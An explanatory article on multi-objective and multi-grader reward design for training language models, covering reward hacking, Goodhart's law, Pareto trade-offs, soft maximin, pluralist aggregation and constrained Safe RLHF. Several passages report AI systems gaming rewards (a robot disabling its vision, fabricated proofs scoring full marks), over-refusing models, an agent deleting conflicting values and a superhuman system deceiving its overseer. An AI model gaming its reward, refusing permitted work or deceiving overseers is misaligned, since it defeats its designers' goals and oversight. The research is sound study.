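# Whether several objectives or several graders free AI training from fixed reward targets

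## Rewards, graders and the ways a target can be fixed

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something, a scoring procedure returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a first stage of training on text to make answers more accurate, more useful or less dangerous. If the score leaves something out or gives credit for the wrong thing, training reinforces the wrong behaviour just as strongly. A common proposal is therefore to replace the single score with several, one for each thing the developers care about, or to use several independent graders. Researchers disagree about whether this frees training from a target fixed in advance or merely supplies more fixed targets.

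### How a score trains a policy

A policy is the behaviour being trained, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, switching the heater on when the room is cold earns the most reward, and the policy settles on doing that. Nobody had to write down when to switch the heater on, but somebody had to choose the 70-degree target.

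With a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. Training samples several answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer ends up at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

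That arithmetic is the same whether the rewards come from a program, a person or another neural network. "Grader" is the general word for whatever produces the score.

### Where the scores come from

Tests are the simplest graders. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starting with a model called R1-Zero. For maths problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For coding problems, a compiler could run the model's program against prepared test cases. A second check rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags, and the total reward was the equally weighted sum of the two. During training, the model's average accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

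Most things people ask of an assistant have no answer key. For these, developers often use a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In the process that *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes, a crowdworker sees a prompt and two responses, and labels one as more helpful or more harmless, depending on the task. From these labels, the reward model learns to score each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of one point means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Training a policy with rewards from such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

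Developers can also skip the human labels and have an existing language model do the grading. This is cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the training signal then inherits the grading model's blind spots and biases.

A rubric gives the judge more structure by listing weighted criteria, often new ones for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question in medicine and science, and gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In one version, a judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. On a toy rubric with one criterion of each kind, an answer that missed only the important one would earn 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In the other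 version, the judge saw the entire rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better overall, but it is harder to see how the judge weighs the criteria against each other.

A rubric may also combine different kinds of grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to grade a criterion when the code can extract and match the relevant content, such as an option letter or a time, and a language model when the criterion requires interpretation. In the standard set-up, these judgments are still added up into a single number, the scalar reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that training maximises this number.

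The full DeepSeek-R1 recipe added more rewards to the tests. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It also added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, because the model had been mixing languages. The published formula sums the rewards, but each general query belonged to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and only the corresponding reward model scored it. So no single answer had to balance helpfulness against safety in its score.

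### Proxies and reward hacking

Every grader above supplies a proxy, a measured score that stands in for what the designers want. An answer check stands in for sound reasoning, and a crowdworker's click stands in for the quality of the advice. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as compression, because the grader reduces the many features designers care about to a single number, and very different answers can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one with the right last line may both earn full marks.

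Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy while what the designers want gets worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is at fault from cases where the rule is reasonable but the training environment has a bug or gap that lets the system bypass the task. Designers need to change the reward in the first case and fix the environment in the second, though the paper notes that the boundary is fuzzy.

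Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal condition. Write J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average from the proxy, and J<sub>true</sub>(π) for what it earns from the true reward, the one that captures what the designers want. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

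J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′).

In words, the proxy ranks the two policies one way and the true reward ranks them the opposite way.

In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these options in opposite order, so the pair is hackable.

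Suppose now that the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. As long as the robot follows a definite plan, the proxy and the true reward never rank two plans in opposite orders, so the proxy is safe in this sense despite being incomplete. This is no longer true if the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine days in ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so it ranks higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, once every randomised policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

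That result is severe, but the condition concerns only whether a reversal exists anywhere among the possible policies. It does not establish whether a training run would ever move from the better policy to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative.

Goodhart's law better describes how training behaves in practice. It is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the remark to the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares it to exams. Marks normally track knowledge, but a student with a strong enough incentive may start to cheat, which raises marks without improving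 understanding. In training, the true reward is expected to rise with the proxy for a while, then fall as the proxy keeps rising.

Optimising an imperfect proxy harder does not always reduce the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of small simulated worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states), drew a true reward and a series of imperfect proxies for each, and optimised the proxies harder and harder. The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This is evidence against treating Goodhart's law as universal, though small worlds with randomly drawn rewards may be a poor guide to language models.

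Majka and El-Mhamdi also reach a mixed verdict, using mathematics. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, then raising the proxy keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal weakens among the top scores. If the error is prone to extreme values, the goal can fall to its minimum while the proxy keeps rising. They suggest that combining several proxies for the same goal might make the result more robust, since individual errors could partly average out. This is one reason for the interest in multiple graders. But the combined score is still a proxy, and Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) treat it as one in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

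### Several scores at once

Averaging makes sense when several graders measure the same thing, but less sense when the scores measure different things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the standard pair in assistant training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete and better organised reply is more helpful but also more harmful, so the annotators rated the two qualities separately. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on one objective with reward models trained on both, and those trained on both did not consistently perform nearly as well as the single-objective models.

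A vector reward keeps such scores separate, in a list with one number per objective. For example, three assistant policies might each be scored from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and then harmlessness, averaged over many conversations. Policy A scores (10, 0) because it does whatever anyone asks, and Policy B scores (0, 10) because it refuses everything. Policy C is middling on both, at (4, 4).

The vectors alone do not determine which policy is best. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that vectors give only a partial ordering of policies. A fourth policy at (3, 3) would be worse than C on both objectives, so nobody who cares about these two objectives would choose it. But switching between any two of A, B and C improves one objective and worsens the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without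 losing on another. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are on it.

To get further, somebody has to supply a combination rule, which turns several scores into one training signal or one choice. Two simple rules already disagree:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average ranks C last, while the minimum ranks it first. Whether other weights would favour C depends on which policies are available. Another kind of rule is a constraint, such as maximising helpfulness while keeping harmlessness at or above some level. C wins if that level is 3, but if it is 5, only B qualifies, so B wins even though it helps nobody.

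Something close to policy B has existed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that some models became much less useful during early RLHF work, which the researchers attributed to over-optimising for harmlessness while under-optimising for helpfulness. The models learned from the data what not to do with a harmful request, but little about what a good response would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

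A combination rule can be a line in a settings file. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers who train models through the company's service, shows how to grade an extracted name by approximate match and an email address by exact match, then average the two scores with the formula "(name + email) / 2". The formula can also use a minimum or a maximum. OpenAI is now retiring the feature, but it illustrates the usual arrangement, in which the scores from several graders are combined into one output by a formula that a person chose before the run began.

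### What somebody can fix in advance

"Fixed target" here means a standard of success that someone sets before the training it governs and that the training does not change. Four separate parts of a design can be fixed in this way.

The objectives are the things that count at all. For the household robot, they might be three rooms or only one, and if the kitchen is missing from the list, no reweighting of the attic and the bedroom will add it. Vamplew and colleagues similarly say that the objectives of any system meant to serve many people must cover everything that any of those people considers relevant. That requirement is hard to meet with a list written beforehand.

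Graders measure the objectives and can change while the objectives stay the same. Crowdworkers, a reward model or a language model with a rubric might judge harmlessness, and each will make its own mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which the grader changes during training. The old reward model may no longer be adequate for the improved policy's answers, so the procedure collects new answers, continues training the reward model on them, and uses the updated model to keep training the policy.

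The combination rule can stay open even when the objectives and graders are fixed. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish two situations. If the designers know in advance how they want to trade off the objectives, training can aim at the single best policy for that trade-off. If the designers do not know, or expect to change their minds, training can produce a set of policies covering different trade-offs, and somebody picks one when the system is in use. In one of their examples, an agent watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the person prefers, and switches to another policy from the set, while the list of objectives stays the same.

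The revision rule determines when and how the other parts change. It may simply be researchers responding to results, as when the helpful-and-harmless assistant turned out unhelpful and they changed the mix of prompts, or it may be part of the algorithm. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model is trained further after each round on new answers mixed with 10% of older data, a schedule set before the first answer was generated. *DeepSeek-R1* used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its second stage, because longer exposure to them could lead to reward hacking. The signal changed during the run, but people had chosen the timetable, so it is hard to call the target fixed or free without specifying which part is meant.

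### Three meanings of escape

The word "escape" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that training no longer uses one number, that the policy can no longer exploit the score, or that nobody has set the standard beforehand. A design can achieve any one of these without the others.

A reward that ranked every policy exactly as its designers would on full reflection would be unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, even though it would be a single number fixed in full before training started. Conversely, a set of policies spread along the Pareto frontier keeps helpfulness and harmlessness separate until somebody chooses a policy, but if the harmlessness grader gives top marks to any answer with a polite disclaimer, every policy in the set may learn to add one. A reward model that keeps learning during the run is not completely fixed beforehand, but it still returns one number, and the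 standard behind its labels, such as whether a maths answer is correct, may never change.

This explains part of the disagreement over multi-objective and multi-grader training. Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate objectives may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a scalar reward, which is a claim about the form of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi are concerned with exploitation, and hope that several metrics will be more robust to it than one. A critic may be right that people still chose the objectives and metrics in advance, but that objection may be compatible with both views.

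## The view that rewards should be kept separate

The firmest advocates of separate rewards object to using any single number as the reward. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observed that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence, and that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept this argument for some abilities, such as imitation, but not for social intelligence, the full use of language, or safe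 behaviour in a world where people want many things at once.

### Several needs and no fixed exchange rate

Part of the argument is biological. Evolution favours whatever leads to reproduction, but an animal does not have reproduction as its goal. It gets hungry and thirsty, avoids pain and seeks company, and reproduction follows from these separate drives. Even salt has several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and detectors of the blood's concentration. Vamplew and colleagues add that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they infer that no single signal could combine the two. Part of the human brain does seem to compare rewards on something like a common scale, but the value of each reward on that scale changes, so that food is worth more to a hungry person and drink to a thirsty one.

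This is good evidence that animals use several signals, but weaker evidence about what a single number could do in a machine, because a formula could include hunger as an input and adjust the trade-offs between goals accordingly. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward might develop internal rewards, as animals did under evolution. They think building in separate rewards is more practical, and that specifying several is usually easier than designing one that captures everything.

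They also object that a sum hides conflicts. Suppose one delivery robot earns +10 for speed and −4 for damage, and another earns +6 for speed and 0 for damage. Both total 6, so the totals don't show which robot broke something. This loss of information also limits how a system can explain its actions. A system with a single reward can report what it perceived and that its action had the highest expected reward. Separate rewards would let it also report what it gave up and what it would have done under different priorities.

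Separate values may also help a system detect situations it isn't equipped to handle. In one of the paper's examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system tracks each objective separately and estimates its uncertainty, it can recognise the unfamiliar trade-off and call a person or shut down. This is a design argument rather than an experimental result, and it assumes animal safety is already one of the objectives.

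In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay for AI safety researchers, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert hope that each objective will check the others. An AI that pursued only human happiness might confine people in a comfortable "gilded cage", but a separate objective for autonomy would count against this. They also acknowledge that adding objectives may make an agent harder to predict, because the objectives can combine in exponentially more ways, and that an agent whose values conflict strongly might have an incentive to delete some of them.

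One reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether the approach was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, since a formula eventually turns the list of values into one number. The same reader saw two advantages in keeping the list. People can inspect it, and they can change the formula while the agent is running. The most developed technical proposals build on the second advantage.

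### Learning one policy or a set of policies

Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose designers balance travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. The price of fuel then rises sharply. A simpler version, with only time and fuel and with invented figures, shows how training one policy for a known trade-off differs from training a set of policies to choose from later.

Say the designers want a single policy, value a minute at 30 cents and pay $1 for a litre of fuel. After each trip, they add up the cost of time and fuel and give the car the negative of the total as its reward. Training then finds the driving style with the lowest average cost, and they keep only that policy. If fuel goes up to $2, they have to change the reward and train again, because the old totals don't show how much of each trip's cost was fuel.

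The alternative is multi-policy learning. After each trip, the car records minutes and litres separately. Training looks for every driving style that would be best under some trade-off, and keeps each one along with its average time and fuel use. Only when the car is in use does somebody supply the prices, and choosing a policy is then a matter of arithmetic:

| Driving style | Minutes | Litres | Cost with fuel at $1 | Cost with fuel at $2 |
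|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 3 | $9.00 | $12.00 |
| Moderate | 25 | 2 | $9.50 | $11.50 |
| Slow | 35 | 1.5 | $12.00 | $13.50 |

The fast style is cheapest when fuel costs $1 a litre, the moderate style at $2, and the slow style above $6. The car can switch styles immediately, without further training. It can also learn about a factor that has no weight today, in case someone gives it weight later.

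This flexibility has two limits. The car can adapt to any new weighting of time and fuel, but it can't account for passengers' motion sickness, because the table has no column for it. The number of possible trade-offs also grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of one tenth that add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten, which is the number of human values in one well-known psychological theory. Vamplew and colleagues report in their 2024 overview that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most research considers two to four.

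Someone must also choose from the set, and critics think this only moves the original problem. Advocates reply that people make this choice later, when they can see the options. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers who build a car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for how it is used.

### Language models that take the weights as an input

Training a separate large language model for every trade-off between objectives would take a great deal of compute and storage. Rewarded Soups instead trains only one copy of the model per objective, then blends the copies' parameters in whatever proportion the user wants. However, blending for every query takes a lot of compute if each user wants a different mix.

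Training one model to read the desired weight for each objective in its prompt means less compute at the time of use. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025). DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the one marked as better more likely relative to the other.

Each training step first draws random weights, for example 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and puts them in front of the user's prompt. The model then produces two answers. Separate reward models, which do not receive the weights as input, score each answer on each objective. The algorithm multiplies each score by its objective's weight, adds the results for each answer, and marks the answer with the higher total as better.

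Suppose the first answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, while the second scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the totals are 0.69 and 0.59, so training favours the first answer. Swapping the weights gives totals of 0.41 and 0.71, so training favours the second. Over many steps, the model learns to answer differently depending on the weights in its prompt.

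Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with conflicting rewards. In one, the model held conversations and was rewarded for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the other, it summarised Reddit posts. One reward model gave higher scores to comprehensive summaries, while the other scored whether the summary followed from the post and tended to give short ones higher scores. The researchers trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and compared their method with four alternatives that used similar amounts of computation. They ran each method at 11 settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other.

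On both tasks and at both sizes, the new method had a better frontier than three of the four alternatives. The exception was a version of Rewarded Soups that also used online DPO. Its specialist copies reached the highest score on each single objective, but it balanced the objectives less well than the new method because each specialist did badly on the objective it had not been trained for. The new method's settings were also evenly spread along the frontier, so changing the weights noticeably changed behaviour.

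Those frontiers are measured in the reward models' own scores, so a policy that exploited a reward model would still look good. A separate large language model, used as a judge, also preferred the new method's answers to those of each alternative on both tasks. The gains are therefore less likely to be an artefact of the reward models, though a model judge also misses some faults.

Training always combines the two scores into one weighted sum, which matters for whether the method escapes fixed reward targets. The user chooses the weights, but the two reward models and the decision to add their scores are set before training starts.

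### Rules that protect the objective doing worst

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can offset any loss on another. Researchers who want to prevent this have proposed other combination rules.

Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives and uses the second only to break ties on the first. Suppose harmlessness comes first, and a cautious assistant scores 9.0 on harmlessness and 2 on helpfulness, while a franker one scores 8.9 and 9. The cautious one wins on harmlessness by a tenth of a point, so its low helpfulness score doesn't matter. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent this kind of preference when scores can take any value in a range.

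Few designers would want a rule this strict, so a common variant sets a threshold. If harmlessness counts only up to 8, both assistants reach the maximum, helpfulness breaks the tie, and the franker one wins. An assistant that scored 7.9 on harmlessness and 10 on helpfulness would still lose to both. The threshold resembles a constraint, except that if no policy reaches it, the rule still picks the most harmless one available.

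Thresholds bring a problem of their own. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, report that in earlier tests an agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful when it was in danger of crossing the safety threshold. They propose a smoother rule that gives extra weight to whichever objective is doing worst without ignoring the others. It first transforms each score x as follows, then adds up the results:

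f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e<sup>−x</sup> otherwise.

Gains therefore count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for more and more. A score of +2 becomes about +1.1, but a score of −2 becomes about −6.4. With three invented options, each scored on two objectives, a plain sum, a strict minimum and soft maximin each choose a different one:

| Option | Scores | Sum | Minimum | Soft maximin |
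|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +12 and −2 | **10** | −2 | −3.8 |
| Y | +2 and +1 | 3 | **1** | 1.8 |
| Z | +9 and +0.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 | **2.9** |

Summing the scores favors X because its large gain outweighs its loss. Using the minimum score rules out Z because its second score is a tenth of a point lower, even though its first score is much higher. Soft maximin rules out X but allows Z, since Z's loss is small relative to its gain.

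Smith and colleagues compared their rule with a thresholded one in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent delivers bottles and may drop and break one if it carries two at a time. The agent received one reward for finishing the job and another for limiting its impact on the surroundings. The researchers judged it on a third measure, hidden from the agent, which included a large penalty for bottles left on the ground.

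Over 100 runs of 5,000 training episodes each, soft maximin averaged 6.54 on this task and the thresholded rule 1.81. Soft maximin also scored slightly higher in a version with unbreakable bottles and in a task about closing doors. By the end of training, the two rules did equally well on all three, so soft maximin's advantage was that it learned faster. On the fourth task, which involves pushing a box aside without trapping it in a corner, soft maximin averaged −10.29 and the thresholded rule 10.76.

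The reason for caution is that soft maximin's scores changed with the units of the rewards, even though the formula stayed the same. Multiplying the impact reward by 10 raised its score on the box task from −10.29 to 10.92, but lowered its score on the breakable bottles task from 6.54 to 4.44. Multiplying the impact reward by 100 lowered the bottles score to −3.49. No scale in the experiment was best for every task.

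Smith and colleagues had already named this the calibration problem in their essay and said that some relative scale between objectives is unavoidable. Even a rule such as "protect the objective that is doing worst" needs one, because somebody has to decide how many broken bottles are as bad as a minute's delay before the rule can identify the worst objective. They also suggested that this kind of rule might weaken Goodhart's law by preventing too much pressure on any one measure, but their experiments did not test that.

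### When the objectives stand for people

So far, the objectives have been qualities such as speed and harmlessness. In the pluralist version, each objective stands for a person or group, and its score measures how well a policy serves them. The aim is to avoid training on an average preference that suits the majority and leaves others out.

Three groups might rate two policies from 0 to 10, giving the first 9, 9 and 1 and the second 6, 6 and 5. The first policy has the higher average, 6.3 to 5.7. Vamplew and colleagues describe two rules that researchers have used to take more account of the worst-off group. The generalised Gini rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first policy gets 4.2 and the second 5.4. With three scores, the Nash rule takes the cube root of their product, which gives 4.3 and 5.6. The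 second policy scores higher under both rules.

The Nash rule helps with the calibration problem because rescaling one group's ratings multiplies every policy's result by the same amount, which leaves the choice unchanged. If the third group had rated the policies out of 100, as 10 and 50, the Nash rule would still choose the second policy. A rule based only on the lowest score would switch to the first policy, whose lowest score would now be 9, compared with 6 for the second.

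Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the strictest of these ideas to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method infers groups of annotators from their preferences and learns a reward model for each group. It then trains one policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. This gives minorities much more influence than an average would, but the method still produces one policy, and the developers choose the minimum as the combination rule before training it.

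More recent work often leaves the compromise undecided. Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model that can balance its objectives differently for each user, though those objectives are qualities of an answer, not groups of people. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps people's preferences separate throughout training. In its example, two teachers value a robot's speed, jump height and energy use differently. The system is not given these underlying rewards, so it has each teacher choose the better clip from pairs of short clips and trains a separate reward model on that teacher's choices alone.

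It then trains a population of policies, each with its own weighting of the teachers, and collects more comparisons from the teachers. Whenever the reward models change, it rescores its stored experience so that the policies do not learn from outdated rewards. At the end, each person affected chooses a policy from the population.

Adikari and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Averaged over five runs, their method came closer than the alternatives to matching an agent with access to the true rewards, on both objectives at once. The results are encouraging for robotics but provide little evidence about conversations with a language model. The method also requires teachers to judge some clips as if they had slightly different priorities, which may be hard to do consistently.

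Each user of a personal assistant can choose their own policy, but a bus timetable or a robot that several people share can follow only one policy at a time. The groups then need a vote or some other procedure to choose it, and Vamplew and colleagues warn that consultation takes time and that voting systems have well-known limitations. Suitable data is also scarce. One of the more diverse collections of feedback on language models is entirely in English and comes from online workers.

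### Changing priorities after training

If a set of policies is available, the system can do some of the choosing itself, like the agent that apologises and switches policy when a person seems displeased. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) extends that idea. Its agent starts with a default policy, or with the one a returning user preferred last time, and uses the user's facial expressions or sounds to estimate which objective is causing any displeasure. It can then switch directly to a better-matching policy or move to the next one along the Pareto frontier, which is slower but less jarring for the user.

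Harland and colleagues present this as a framework and do not test it. They acknowledge that it corrects a mistake only after somebody has experienced it, and that an agent reviewing its own behaviour could obscure problems such as reward hacking. They also say that switching between policies is not strictly learning, because the policies themselves do not change. A user's reactions, such as a frown, can move the agent to any policy in the set but cannot add a new one.

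The designs differ a good deal in what they leave undecided:

| Design | Still open once training begins | Already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Set of policies, with a later choice | The trade-off | Objectives and graders |
| Weights in the prompt | The weights | Objectives, graders and the use of a weighted sum |
| Lexicographic ordering or soft maximin | Nothing, in the basic version | Objectives, graders, scales and combination rule |
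| MaxMin-RLHF | Which group is worst off at a given moment | Groups, their reward models and the use of the minimum |
| Separate reward models for several teachers | The reward models and the trade-off between teachers | The teachers and the schedule for asking them |
| Switching policies in response to reactions | The user's estimated priorities | Objectives, policies and the method of reading reactions |

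In every row, the list of objectives, or of people who count, stays fixed. Harland and colleagues suggest that users' reactions might reveal an objective missing from the list, but their agent cannot add it.

Vamplew and colleagues go further with a "review-and-adjust cycle". The system learns a set of policies, an overseer selects one, and the system carries it out. The overseer then reviews the results and the system's explanation of its choice. The review may lead to a different choice of policy, which needs no new training, or to a new objective. The overseer could be a person, the AI itself or another AI. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman system might deceive the overseer.

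This cycle is the only proposal here that allows all four parts of the design to be revised, including the objectives. The revisions happen between rounds of training, and the overseer decides what counts as a reason for one. Adding an objective also takes much more work than changing the weights. The car with three driving styles can adjust to a fuel price it has never encountered, but if its owners add motion sickness to the list of objectives, it needs more time on the road to learn which styles make people ill.

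## The view that limits and several graders make a reward hard to exploit

Supporters of the engineering case for several scores have a more modest aim than keeping trade-offs open. They accept that somebody will choose the targets and that some will be wrong, and they want to limit the damage a wrong target can do. If training stops pushing a score up once it reaches a certain level, the policy is less likely to exploit that score's flaws. And if no single grader decides the reward, an answer that fools one grader gains less.

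### How a limit works during training

The usual method needs a reward to raise and a cost to hold down. For an assistant, the reward might measure helpfulness and the cost might measure harm. The designers choose a limit d, and training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward J<sub>R</sub> whose average cost J<sub>C</sub> is no more than d:

maximise J<sub>R</sub>(π) subject to J<sub>C</sub>(π) ≤ d.

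Algorithms such as GRPO need one number per answer, so designers turn the condition into a penalty. They multiply the excess cost by a number λ (lambda), which is never negative, and subtract the result from the reward:

J<sub>R</sub>(π) − λ(J<sub>C</sub>(π) − d).

Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. If λ stayed constant, this would be an ordinary weighted sum, but the algorithm keeps adjusting it. It trains the policy for a while with the current λ, measures the average cost, and then applies this rule:

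new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d), or 0 if that would be negative.

Suppose the limit is 1, λ starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.5. For one prompt, the model can give a frank answer with a reward of 8 and a cost of 4, or a careful answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 1. With invented average costs, three rounds might go as follows. The scores omit the constant λd, which is the same for both answers.

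| Round | λ | Frank answer | Careful answer | Policy's average cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 − 2 = **6** | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 1.5 = **3.5** | 1.6 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 8 − 7.2 = 0.8 | 5 − 1.8 = **3.2** | 0.6 | 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6 |

In the first round the penalty is too weak, so training favours the frank answer and the average cost is three times the limit. λ then rises, and training favours the careful answer. By the third round the policy is safer than the limit requires, so λ falls slightly. If λ fell below 1, training would favour the frank answer again.

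*IR³* (2026), which uses the method to cap a learned measure of reward hacking, compares λ to an automatic thermostat. λ adjusts how strongly training enforces the cap, but the cap itself stays fixed, like the temperature someone sets on a thermostat.

### A limit on harmful answers

In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied this method to a chatbot in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The team used these labels and the separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness to train two models. One was a reward model for helpfulness. The other was a cost model, which learned to give harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number.

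Ideally, every answer a model might give would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the team limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter or looser. A limit on the average can still allow an extremely harmful answer. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero.

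The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and used those models to train the chatbot. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the chatbot with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and added the prompts that worked to the training data. According to the crowdworkers' labels, the share of harmful answers on a set of test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final chatbot more helpful than the original. By the third round the chatbot was already fairly safe, and training mostly kept it that way.

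The fresh data and the attacks may account for much of that improvement. A comparison with fixed weights is better evidence about λ itself. The team trained chatbots on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Multiples of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the other's expense. Multiples of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adjustable λ did better than either. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and a finer search between 1 and 2 might have narrowed the gap. Whether some fixed weight can always match a limit is a separate, mathematical question.

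### What later work added

Researchers still start from this design. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard form of constrained RLHF and uses reward and cost models that the Peking University team released. The user still specifies the limit as a number.

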